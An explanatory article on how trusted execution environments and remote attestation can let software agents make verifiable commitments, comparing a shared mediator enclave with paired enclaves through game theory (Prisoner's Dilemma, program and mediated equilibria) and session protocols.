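# One shared enclave or two: how agents can use trusted hardware to make binding agreements

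## What are the two designs, and what problem do they address?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a chip feature that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. The chip can also produce signed evidence of which program it is running. Cloud companies sell TEEs mostly as a way to keep customers' data private, but two parties who distrust each other can also use the signed evidence when they each leave a decision to a software agent. Each party can check what kind of agent the other is using before taking a step they might regret.

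In the first design, both parties give their instructions to a single isolated program, which works out a joint result. In the second, each party runs an agent in its own isolated program, and the agent can act once it has proof of what the other side is running.

### A promise that nobody can check

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a software agent. Alice and Bob are the *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf the agents act. The agents meet once, and each has to pick one of two actions without seeing the other's pick. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used the example of disk space: an agent cooperates by opening some of its principal's disk to others, and defects by keeping it shut. Give the four possible results these payoffs, Alice's first:

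| | Bob's agent cooperates | Bob's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Program Equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge attach the same numbers to the original story of two prisoners questioned separately, where the payoff is the number of years a prisoner saves out of a possible five. If both stay silent, they serve two years each, and if both talk, they serve four each. If only one talks, that prisoner goes free and the other serves all five.

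If Bob's agent cooperates, Alice's gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob's agent defects, Alice's gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Alice does better by defecting in both cases, so she defects. Bob does the same, and they get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. The problem extends well beyond prisons and disks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells it as a swap of two caps, in which each owner would like the trade but would do better still by keeping their own cap and receiving the other.

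A promise from Bob to cooperate would change none of the numbers in the table. If Alice believes him and cooperates, Bob gets 3 for keeping his word and 5 for breaking it. Alice can see this, so she gives the promise no weight, and Bob has the same reason to ignore hers. Each of them wants to say, as van der Hoek and colleagues put it, "I'll cooperate if he will", and to have the condition actually hold.

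A programmer can write that condition into an agent's program for anyone to read, but Bob can show Alice one program and run another. She sees only the messages that come from his server. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday version of this problem, in which a developer advertises a safety filter on an online agent and users cannot tell whether the filter ran.

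### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz had worked out what would follow if that gap were closed. In his version of the game, the players submit programs to a computer, and each program may read the text of the others before it chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by switching programs while the others keep theirs. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, he proposed a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and otherwise defects. When Alice and Bob both submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects, and the best he can get is 1. So he has no reason to switch, even though the agents meet only once and no court enforces the deal. The test is crude, though, because two programs can behave identically and still differ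 in their text, as van der Hoek and colleagues point out, in which case both players lose the cooperation they wanted.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz assumes a computer that both players trust to run exactly the programs they submitted and to show each program the other's true text. The paper does not explain where such a computer would come from. *Lean-Verified Handshake*, a paper on commitment devices for AI agents, criticizes existing devices for either requiring agents to read each other's source code or existing only on paper. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are a candidate for the computer Tennenholtz assumes.

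### What the hardware provides

An *enclave* is a program or a whole virtual machine that the hardware isolates so that the computer's operator should be unable to read or alter it. The *host* is that operator, who also has physical possession of the computer. The *vendor* is the chip maker.

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial for programmers, uses a virtual machine that anyone can rent. The machine is a c3-standard-4 in one of Google's American data centres, and it runs the Ubuntu operating system on an Intel processor. The processor has Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for isolating an entire virtual machine. If Bob rents this machine for his agent, the virtual machine is the enclave, Google is the host, Intel is the vendor and Bob is only a tenant.

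As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a *measurement* of what it loads. This is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all. On TDX it is 48 bytes long, written as 96 characters in the IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft internet standard. One register holds the measurement of the firmware that starts the virtual machine. Alice learns little about Bob's agent from this value, since it is the same for every customer using the same Google firmware. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, measurements of the rest of the start-up sequence go into further registers, and users can add measurements of their own software to one of them. The measurement of Bob's agent has to be included in that register.

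Measuring an AI agent means measuring more than its code, because the same code with a different model is a different agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that separately measures an agent's code, its language model, its adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model), its data and the policy it has to follow.

An *attestation* is a statement, signed with keys that the vendor certifies, that an enclave with a given measurement produced a given message. To get one from Bob's machine, Alice sends a nonce, a string of random bytes that she has never used before. Bob's virtual machine passes the nonce to the processor and gets back a report containing the measurements and the nonce. A small Intel enclave on the same physical machine verifies that the report was made there and signs it. Following Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, Alice then checks that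 the signature traces back to Intel, that the security-critical components are at the level she requires, that the measurements are the ones she expected, and that the nonce is hers, which rules out an old attestation that Bob kept. The enclave can also put a public key in the same field as the nonce, so that Alice can encrypt messages that only the enclave can open. Pass, Shi and Tramèr stress in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that every one of these messages still passes through the host.

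If the isolation holds and Intel's keys are safe, Alice now knows which code is running and that it runs on a genuine chip. Jin and colleagues tried to cheat such a system by changing a line of the attested code, a byte of the attestation or the text of the agent's reply, and verification detected every attempt.

Alice still doesn't know whether the code is any good. The safety filter in the same experiments caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a test set, so a harmful answer can come with a valid proof that the filter ran. To find out what code a measurement stands for, she also has to get the source code, build it herself and check that she gets the same number. She then has to read that code with some suspicion and check that it locks out the agent's own principal, Bob, as well as the host. In Google's tutorial, readers log in to the virtual machine and install tools on it, which is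 harmless in a tutorial. But an agent on a machine like that would not commit Bob to anything, because he could log in and replace it after Alice had done her checks.

She also doesn't know who has the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that attestations carry no evidence of where a processor is, and that vendors' guarantees don't cover some attacks by people who can physically tamper with it. Evidence of whose premises the machine is in, called *location assurance*, has to come from another source. Google offers a version of it by keeping a registry of its own machines, in which the tutorial looks up the processor's identifier.

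Finally, an attestation does not guarantee that the enclave will keep running. In Pass and colleagues' formal model, an enclave computes only when its host calls it with an input. If the host stops calling, the enclave does nothing further, but the attestation Alice already holds remains valid.

### One enclave for both sides

In the *shared mediator* design, Alice and Bob each submit a strategy to the same enclave, which computes the joint outcome. A *strategy* here is the program, prompt or private parameters that a principal submits to fix how the agent will act. Alice, Bob or an outsider may have written the mediating program, but both principals must accept it, and each checks its measurement before sending anything. The enclave runs on one machine with one host, who may be an outsider or one of the two principals.

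This is close to what Tennenholtz described, and *Program Equilibrium* remarks that the computer can be viewed as a mediator. A practical advantage is that the principals need no special hardware. Pass and colleagues give the example of several hospitals that want to analyse their medical records together but have only ordinary computers, so they send the records to one cloud server with a secure processor.

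To bind Alice and Bob, the enclave needs the authority to carry out the result, for example by holding the access keys to both disks or the money. If it only announces that both sides should cooperate, Alice faces the same payoffs as before and still gets 5 by defecting if Bob cooperates. Tennenholtz noted that a computer that runs the players' programs need not have the authority to carry out their choices.

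*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for an inventor who wants to sell an idea. She can't prove its worth without revealing it, but once she does, the buyer can leave without paying. In the scheme, the inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into a secure environment. The inventor's agent reveals the idea to the buyer's agent, which has a spending limit, and the two bargain. If both accept, the environment releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either backs out, it deletes the session. In the paper's model, an idea worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 50 to the inventor alone sells for 75, because the agents split the gain of 50 equally. Either side can decline to take part, in which case there is no protection and the inventor reveals nothing. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) puts language models in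 these roles, with a prompt that lets the seller's agent decide what technical information to disclose.

### An enclave for each side

In the *paired enclaves* design, Alice and Bob each have an enclave, and each relies on the attestation from the other's enclave. Each principal owns a machine or rents one from a host, and each enclave acts for its own side. The point about authority applies here too. If Bob's enclave holds a key to his disk and Bob keeps a copy at home, Alice can't rely on the attestation even though it is true.

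*A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes a distinction similar to the one between one enclave and two. It separates computation that data owners outsource to a single server from computation that they run jointly without giving up control of their data. For agents, however, the two-enclave design comes in two forms that have little in common beyond the number of machines.

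The first is the *duplicated program*. Alice and Bob agree on one program, and both enclaves run it on both sides' inputs, so the shared mediator exists in two copies. In a protocol of this kind by Pass and colleagues, the enclaves exchange the inputs in encrypted form, and each principal reads the result from their own machine. In the running example, both principals submit "cooperate if the other side does", both enclaves arrive at the same pair of actions, and each carries out its own half. The enclaves can also check each other easily, by making Tennenholtz's comparison of texts with hashes. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that when every machine runs the same image, an enclave can look up its own measurement and require the same measurement from its peer.

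With *separate programs*, each enclave runs its own side's agent, which decides what to do based on what the other agent is attested to be. Alice and Bob each write their own agent, so they never have to agree on code. Alice's might cooperate only with agents whose measurements she has studied and approved. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of trusted hardware for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) picture multi-agent systems in much this way, with each agent in its own attested enclave. They judge that several of the hardware components are ready for targeted use, but that no established framework yet combines them.

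Separate programs also have a circular dependency that the duplicated program avoids. If Alice's agent contains the measurement of Bob's, and Bob's contains the measurement of hers, then writing Bob's measurement into Alice's code changes Alice's measurement, which changes Bob's code, and so on. The usual solutions are to have a trusted third party vouch for the measurements, or to load them after the hardware has measured the code. Imamura found another in a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, which implies that a program can be written to reproduce its own source code, and that a group of programs can do the same for one another. Each agent reconstructs the other's source code, builds it and computes the measurement itself. This worked in a demonstration with two enclaves on Amazon's cloud, although building the other agent's image took about 100 times as long as hashing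 its source code. Each agent also has to carry the other's source code, which Alice or Bob may not be willing to share.

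## Which agreements can each design support?

Game theorists have a model of a trusted go-between that closely fits the shared mediator. *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) defines a *mediator* as a reliable entity that can ask players for the right to play on their behalf and that responds to their messages by a rule set in advance. It cannot force anyone to use it, and players who decline can still play the game themselves. An enclave fits this definition if it has some way to act for its users, because its measurement identifies the rule and neither Alice nor Bob has to submit anything.

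### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the formal definition of a mediator. It consists of the messages each player may send and, for every group of players who might delegate, a rule that turns the group's messages into actions for its members. With two players, the possible groups are Alice alone, Bob alone, and both. The rule may choose actions at random, and it may correlate the members' actions. In a *minimal* mediator, the only possible message is "play for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that minimal mediators can support every equilibrium that more elaborate ones can.

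*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, defines a *mediated equilibrium* as a mediator under which no player gains by withdrawing while everyone else delegates. Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly sought a stronger kind, which also withstands groups of players withdrawing together.

For Alice's and Bob's disks, the rule can be very short. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, worked out this rule for slightly different payoffs. With the payoffs used here, the game becomes:

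| | Bob delegates | Bob cooperates himself | Bob defects himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice cooperates herself** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects herself** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob delegates, Alice gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by defecting on her own. If she cooperates on her own, the mediator defects for Bob and she gets 0. Delegating is therefore her best reply, and the same is true for Bob, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium. If Bob instead cooperates on his own, Alice gets 5 whether she delegates or defects, and if he defects, she gets 1 either way. Delegating is *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than her other options and is sometimes better, so she doesn't have to predict what Bob will do.

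This depends on how the mediator acts for a lone delegator. If it cooperated for Alice after Bob had withdrawn, Bob could defect and get 5, so he would have no reason to delegate.

The game in the table has another equilibrium, in which neither agent delegates and both defect. Each gets 1, and neither can do better by delegating alone. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that mutual defection remains an equilibrium in all the social dilemmas they study, whichever mechanism they add. A mediator makes it safe to try cooperating, but doesn't guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

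The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an easy case, because a lone delegator would want to defect anyway. In other games, the threat can hurt the people who delegated. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives an example about choosing restaurants, in which a mediator could punish someone by sending everyone else to the same place, which harms them all. In the paper's alternative, every player submits an action and answers yes or no to delegation. The mediator then looks for actions that raise the delegators' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. If Alice and Bob both submitted "defect" and "yes", this mediator would switch both to cooperating, since each would then get 3 instead of 1.

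### The same deal between separate programs

In the two-enclave design, Alice and Bob each have an enclave running an agent they wrote. Alice's agent cooperates if the other enclave's measurement is on a list she has approved, and otherwise it defects. She adds the measurement of Bob's agent once she has established that it cooperates with hers, and Bob does the same for her agent. Both agents then cooperate, and each side gets 3. If Bob loads a different program, its measurement won't be on Alice's list, so her agent defects and he gets at most 1. Each side has the same incentive to keep running the approved program as under the mediator, 3 against 1.

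But the equilibrium is weaker in one way, because no program is weakly dominant. Whatever program Alice submits, Bob could submit one that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Alice would then get at most 1, but she would have earned 5 with a program that always defects and differs even slightly in its text from the one she submitted. The mediated game avoids this problem as long as Bob has to choose without knowing whether Alice delegated.

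Approved lists are as brittle as Tennenholtz's comparison of texts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) tries to avoid this weakness. Testing what the other program does would be less brittle. Programs could look for a proof that the other will cooperate, but this may be infeasible if the other program is a large neural network. Van der Hoek and colleagues have programs check logical conditions on each other's behaviour, using a simplified programming language. Even in that language, deciding whether a set of strategies has a consistent outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

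Alice's agent could instead simulate Bob's. If Bob's agent also starts by simulating Alice's, the simulations never end. Cooper and colleagues build on a fix that Oesterheld published in 2019. His program cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs are paired, some simulation in the chain eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every program above it copies that action. If that probability is 10%, the chain is nine simulations long on average.

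The drawback is that the program occasionally cooperates with a defector. If Bob submits a program that always defects, he gets 5 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.4. He would get 3 from mutual cooperation, so he has no reason to defect. But to simulate Bob's agent, Alice's enclave needs a copy it can run, and the measurement is only a hash.

### What the two sides have to agree on

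With a shared mediator, Alice and Bob must agree on one program. If the mediator is minimal, neither needs to know anything about the other's agent, because the mediator's rule determines both actions. With separate programs, each has to predict how the other's agent will treat their own, and predicting an agent built around a language model is much harder than reading a two-line rule. A shared mediator loses much of this advantage if it contains language models, as in the scheme of Stephenson and colleagues, where two AI agents bargain inside the enclave.

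Tewolde and colleagues tested whether AI agents can agree on a mediator. They put agents built on language models from 2024 and 2025 into four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each agent to maximise its own points. Each agent proposed a mediator, voted for the proposals it approved of, and then decided whether to delegate to the winner. The average payoff rose from 0.07 without any mechanism to 0.70 with a mediator, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

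The proposals were mostly sound. Delegating was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about trusting a business partner. The more common problem was that two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. In a simulated population where better-scoring models displaced the rest, the average reached 1.00. The researchers' own software played the mediator in these experiments, so the agents had no reason to doubt that it would follow its rule. They would have reason to doubt a mediator running in a real enclave on somebody else's machine.

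### One coin for both sides

Separate programs start at a disadvantage when an agreement depends on chance. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a 2026 position paper by Madmon and Tennenholtz, gives the example of two principals whose negotiation agents need a common message format. One principal has a powerful language model and prefers free-form language. The other pays more for every word its model processes and prefers a rigid structure. In a simplified version, the first principal, Alice, gets 2 and the second, Bob, gets 1 if both agents use free-form language. The payoffs are reversed if both use the structured format, and each principal gets 0 if the formats differ.

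Either format works, but each favours one agent. A mediator can toss a fair coin to choose the format for both agents, so the formats always match and Alice and Bob each get 1.5 on average.

Agents that randomise separately do much worse. In the original game's equilibrium where both randomise, each agent picks its own side's favourite with probability 2/3, because that leaves the other side indifferent between the two formats. Alice's agent uses free-form language 2/3 of the time and Bob's 1/3 of the time. They match with probability 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and each side's average payoff is 2/3.

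Programs that can read each other improve on this only slightly. They can make each other toss fair coins by punishing any program that doesn't. The formats then match half the time and each side gets 3/4, the highest equal payoff that two independent coins can produce. Cooper and colleagues restate a general result from Tennenholtz that programs without a common source of randomness can reach only the payoffs that independent choices could produce.

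Paired enclaves can generate shared randomness. Each enclave picks a random bit and sends the other a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the bit without revealing it. Once both have received the commitments, they reveal the bits and use Alice's format if the bits are equal and Bob's if they differ. The result is fair as long as either bit is random. Both agents need to contain this procedure, so even independently written programs have to share some of their design. One side could also bias the result by cutting off the exchange when it dislikes the outcome.

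### The power to carry out the result

A mediator needs no enforcement power to settle the message format. Suppose it tosses the coin and recommends free-form language to both agents. Bob's agent gets 1 by following the recommendation and 0 by ignoring it, so it follows. Recommending cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't work, because each agent still gets more by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues note that letting one player publicly commit to an action before the other moves doesn't help either.

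Davis and colleagues give an example in which the mediator must be able both to toss a coin and to act for the players. In a two-player version, each player has one computing job to run on either of two machines. The slow machine always costs its user 1.1. The fast one costs nothing if one job uses it and 1 each if both do. The fast machine costs each player less whatever the other does, so both use it and pay 1. A mediator that acts for both can toss a coin to decide whose job goes on the slow machine, which lowers the average cost to 0.55 each. If one player refuses, the mediator puts the other's job on the fast machine, and the refuser pays at least 1. If the mediator could only recommend a machine, the player who lost the toss would ignore the recommendation and pay 1 on the fast machine instead of 1.1 on the slow one.

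An enclave can enforce an agreement by holding deposits instead of controlling the action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Alice's and Bob's payoffs, a player gains at most 2 by defecting. Suppose each leaves a deposit of 3 with the enclave, which pays a defector's deposit to the other side. If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0 + 3 = 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, because the two lost deposits cancel out. Cooperating is better in both cases. Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts of this general kind, with payments that depend on the players' actions and take effect only if everyone accepts. The average payoff was 0.80, somewhat higher than with mediators. But the enclave needs reliable evidence of whether each side opened its disk, which it would already have if it had opened the disks itself.

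An outsider who can only promise rewards has less leverage. Tennenholtz describes one whose only power is that players believe its promises to pay. It can sometimes steer them without spending anything, by promising large payments for outcomes that never occur, but only if the desired outcome is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one, so the outsider would have to pay Alice and Bob at least 2 each.

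When the enclaves act directly, the paired design divides the authority between them, and each holds only its own side's key. Some rights cannot be transferred. Tennenholtz remarks that members of Israel's parliament cannot give a mediator their right to vote, though they could commit to following its algorithm. Agents also have to grant authority for long enough. In games with many rounds, Ivanov and colleagues had agents hand over control for a set number of steps at a time, and found that longer terms gave the mediator more power.

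### Mediating the choice of agent

Madmon and Tennenholtz apply mediation earlier, when principals choose which agents to deploy. Each principal picks a language model, a prompt, tools and a training method, and each principal's payoff depends on what the other picks. In one of their examples, two principals deploy agents to bargain over a contract. The first chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. The second makes the same choice and also decides whether to add a market-price tool, which makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power to its owner. When both act in their own interest, they choose cheap models and the second adds the tool, giving each a payoff of 3.90. With two strong models and no tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23.

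The mediators in the paper restrict which agents are available, attach payments to certain choices, recommend choices by a joint lottery, or control what information the principals receive, but they never play on anyone's behalf. Banning the tool in the contract example raises the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. All of that gain goes to the first principal, while the second principal's payoff drops from 3.90 to 3.85.

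The paper also uses data from 13 language models that bargained in pairs. Without intervention, the principals would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both principals to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11%, but only if one outdated Gemini model was also excluded. With that model available, there was another equilibrium with a lower combined payoff than with no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, and giving vouchers to principals who complied, raised the combined payoff by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers. These gains come from computed equilibria, and nobody has shown that real principals would choose this way.

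Trusted hardware would suit the contract example, though the paper doesn't use it. The second principal could deploy the strong model without the tool on condition that the first also deploys a strong model, and each could check the other's attestation before bargaining starts. This is program equilibrium with the choice of agent as the action. But the first principal would gain only 0.01 from the deal, so almost any cost of running the enclaves would outweigh the gain.

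### Can either design imitate the other?

For two players, the two designs can support almost the same agreements, if agreements are compared only by their payoffs. A player's floor is the payoff they can secure when the other player does their worst to them. A mediator can support any average payoffs that a joint lottery over actions can produce, provided that each player gets at least their floor, because it can threaten to hold a player who withdraws to that floor. Cooper and colleagues prove the same result for programs that share a source of randomness, except that each player must get strictly more than their floor.

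In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 1, so lopsided deals are possible as well as fair ones. If Bob's agent always cooperates and Alice's defects a third of the time, she averages about 3.67 and he averages 2. Bob still prefers this to getting 1. Neither design determines which deal the two sides will choose.

A shared enclave can imitate separate programs by accepting both agents, showing each the other's code, running them and carrying out their choices. It does the job of the computer that Tennenholtz assumed in 2004, and it can also supply a shared coin. But both agents have to fit inside one enclave, along with any models, data and tools they need, and both principals have to accept the same host and give the enclave authority over their actions. An agent in its own enclave can deal with Bob and then with someone else without moving, whereas the shared design requires every new pair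 to find an enclave that both accept.

Conversely, paired enclaves can replace a mediator if each runs a copy of the mediator's program. Alice and Bob can no longer write their own agents independently. The two copies must also reach the same result, which is easy for a fixed rule. But if the program uses a language model whose output is partly random, both copies must use the same random numbers and process them identically. Otherwise one copy might report a deal while the other reports none.

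A single enclave that holds both the idea and the payment can release them together. Two enclaves release them separately, so one side may receive its half before the other does.

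## How does a session run in each design?

Before an enclave can release anything, Alice and Bob have to get their strategies into it without the host reading or replacing them. Pass and colleagues wrote protocols for both designs in 2017. They wrote them for secure computation in general rather than for agents, so a few details need to change when the enclave acts on the result instead of just reporting it.

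### A session with a shared mediator

With two principals, the protocol for a single enclave goes like this:

1. The host loads the agreed program. The enclave makes a pair of keys for each principal and returns the two public keys with an attestation.
2. Alice checks the attestation. She picks a fresh secret key for the reply, encrypts it together with her strategy under her public key, and sends the result to the host. Bob does the same.
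3. The host passes both messages to the enclave, which returns a list of what it received, again with an attestation. Alice checks that her own message is on the list, unchanged.
4. Alice and Bob tell each other the enclave's identifier, a random number that appears in all its attestations. If the identifiers match, each sends the enclave an encrypted "ok".
5. Once it has both, the enclave computes the result and encrypts a copy for each principal with the reply keys.

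Step 4 is necessary because Alice can't confirm from the attestation alone that Bob is in her enclave. The host could start two enclaves from the same program, put Alice in one and Bob in the other, and invent a partner for each. Both enclaves would have the right measurement. Alice would find her own message on the list, but she couldn't read the other one to see whose it was. Alice and Bob can detect this by comparing identifiers over a channel that the host doesn't control.

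If the enclave holds the keys to both disks, it opens or shuts them in step 5, and Alice and Bob use the encrypted copies only to learn what it did.

EigenCloud, which runs customers' programs in TEEs, describes a small system of this kind in *Your AI Agent Could Be Lying. These 15 Can't*. In this demonstration, people submit their salaries to one enclave, where a classifier checks each entry against public rules. Once enough valid entries have come in, the enclave reveals them all at once, along with medians and percentiles. Until then nobody can read any entry, including the developer. The system suits situations where everyone wants to share and nobody wants to go first, but participants submit facts rather than strategies. Counting valid entries also doesn't establish who sent them. Step 4 solves this problem for Alice and Bob.

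### A session with a duplicated program

With two enclaves, Alice and Bob each load a copy of the agreed program on their own machine, set to play one side's part. The enclaves first establish a shared secret key through a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard method for two parties to derive the same secret key by exchanging values that anyone may see. Each enclave picks a random secret number and returns a public value computed from it, with an attestation. Alice and Bob swap these, and each checks that the other's attestation is for the right program, part and session.

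Alice then gives her enclave Bob's public value and her strategy. The enclave derives the shared key and encrypts the strategy, and Alice sends the encrypted strategy to Bob. When Bob's encrypted strategy arrives, her enclave decrypts it, runs the program on both strategies and returns the result to her. Bob's enclave does the same computation on the same inputs. In both this design and the shared one, the amount of cryptography is small and fixed, however long the program runs.

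This protocol lets an agent cheat if its enclave acts on the result. Alice's own software checks Bob's attestation outside the enclave, and the enclave accepts whatever public value she passes in. Suppose her enclave holds the key to her disk. She could run it against an invented Bob who defects, and it would keep her disk locked while the real Bob's enclave unlocked his. An enclave that acts for its principal therefore has to check the other side's attestation itself. In ordinary secure computation, inventing a partner does no harm, because Alice gets a meaningless result and learns nothing about Bob's strategy.

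The program also contains a deliberate backdoor. When Alice asks for the result, she can supply an extra value, which the enclave will output and sign instead of the real result. Honest users leave this value empty. Pass and colleagues added the backdoor because their security proof needs a way to fake a session. Because of it, Bob can't take a result signed by Alice's enclave as proof of anything, and Alice could dictate what an enclave with her disk key does. A version for agents would have to drop the backdoor, and the published proof would then no longer cover it. The shared program has a backdoor too, but only someone with a special key can use it, and it only changes what that one principal is told, so it wouldn't affect what the mediator does with the disks.

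### A session between separate programs

When Alice and Bob each run their own agent, each sends their strategy only to their own enclave. Each agent checks what the other is, and then the two exchange offers or actions.

Imamura gives a protocol for the agents to check each other. They swap nonces and fresh public keys, then derive a shared key. Each produces an attestation covering the other's nonce, both public keys and a value derived from the shared key. Each then compares the other's measurement with the one it expects, and neither sends anything else until both checks pass. This amounts to two ordinary one-way attestations, one in each direction. Imamura ran the protocol with software imitations of security chips, so the test shows the order of the steps but not the protection real hardware would give.

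In the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents could stop there, since each already knows whether to cooperate. In a negotiation they then trade offers until one side accepts.

If an agent is built on a language model, the ordinary code around the model should check the attestation. *Security awareness in LLM agents* points out that a model can learn about its surroundings only from its context window. A model that reads "the attestation is valid" has to rely on whatever program put that sentence there.

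Molt Negotiation demonstrates the separate-programs design. EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* (2026) presents it as a proof of concept and the winner of a contest the company held in February 2026. Each agent's strategy stays in its own TEE, and only the offers pass between them. The system signs every move, and when the agents agree, a blockchain escrow makes the payment. EigenCloud's account has no step in which one agent checks the other's attestation before bargaining. Without that step, the enclaves keep the strategies private, but neither agent can make its behaviour depend on which program the other is running.

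### When each program needs the other's hash

When the enclaves do the checking, they face the circular dependency between measurements. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) compares it to a deadlock, because each developer is waiting for the other's program to be final before finishing their own.

The simplest solution is to run identical code in both enclaves, so that each can check that its peer's measurement matches its own. This suits the duplicated program, but the protocol of Pass and colleagues would need a change. It writes each copy's role into the program, which gives Alice's copy and Bob's different measurements, so the role would have to be supplied as a setting instead. The method is clumsier for separate programs because each machine has to carry both agents' code.

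They could also finish their programs first, then supply the expected measurements as configuration. Each agent loads a list containing both measurements when it starts. Bob could load a different list without changing his code's measurement, so the attestation must also include a hash of the list. This doesn't bring back the circular dependency, because Alice's agent doesn't need this hash in advance. It only has to check that Bob's agent loaded the same list it did.

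A signed policy is more flexible. Alice and Bob each have a signing key before either program exists, so both programs can contain both public keys and accept any list that both Alice and Bob have signed. Both signatures must be required. Intel's older enclaves also report who signed their code, and many systems trust everything from a given developer, but Chen and Zhang decided against this for developers who don't trust each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if Alice's agent accepted anything that Bob had signed, he could sign a program that defects.

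MAGE relies on how Intel's hardware computes a measurement. The hardware goes through a program from beginning to end, updating a running hash as it goes. Alice and Bob each calculate the running hash of their own code, then both append the same table of the two hashes. To find Bob's final measurement, Alice's enclave starts from his running hash in the table and continues it over the whole table, which takes about 22 millionths of a second. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof, on a model of a different kind of processor, that two enclaves using this method can rely on each other's signed results even if hostile code carries the messages between them.

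Imamura's method, in which each agent rebuilds the other from source, took about seven seconds in the test on Amazon's cloud. It doesn't depend on how a particular chip computes its hashes, and it lets Alice's agent read Bob's code and confirm that his agent checks hers in return. But with either of these two methods, changing one program changes the other's measurement, so if Bob corrects a typo, Alice has to redeploy. With a signed policy, they only need to sign a new list.

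### Counting machines and checks

For two principals, the three kinds of session compare as follows:

| | Shared mediator | Duplicated program | Separate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines with a TEE** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Attestations** | 2, from the same enclave | 2, one from each enclave | 2, one from each enclave |
| **Checks** | 4, two by each principal | 2, one by each side | 2, one by each agent |
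| **Where Alice's strategy goes** | The mediator | Both enclaves | Her own enclave |

The shared mediator needs a second attestation to confirm which messages the enclave received. A simpler version could omit this attestation, but then the host could alter the inputs unnoticed.

The figures for paired enclaves apply when Alice and Bob run their own machines. If they rent the machines, each also has to check their own enclave, because the host could have loaded different software, and this raises the total to four checks.

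The shared design scales better. With ten principals, it still needs one machine, and each principal makes two checks, for a total of 20. If ten separate agents all check one another, they need ten machines and 90 checks.

### An attestation as evidence

Pass and colleagues also studied whether such protocols stay secure regardless of what other programs run at the same time, a property called *universal composability*. If both parties have a secure processor, the duplicated program has this property. If even one party lacks a secure processor and there is no other trusted setup, no protocol can have it for computations in general. If only a server has a secure processor, as with a shared mediator, the protocol can have it with an extra piece of setup.

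An attestation can reveal to outsiders that a session took place, because it remains valid after the session and outside it. The vendor's keys are the same for every user and application. Suppose Bob has no secure processor and shows a journalist an attestation from a session. He couldn't have made it himself, so it is evidence that a session took place, even if it doesn't identify the chip. If Bob does have a secure processor, he could have run the program at home and produced the same attestation, so the journalist learns nothing from it.

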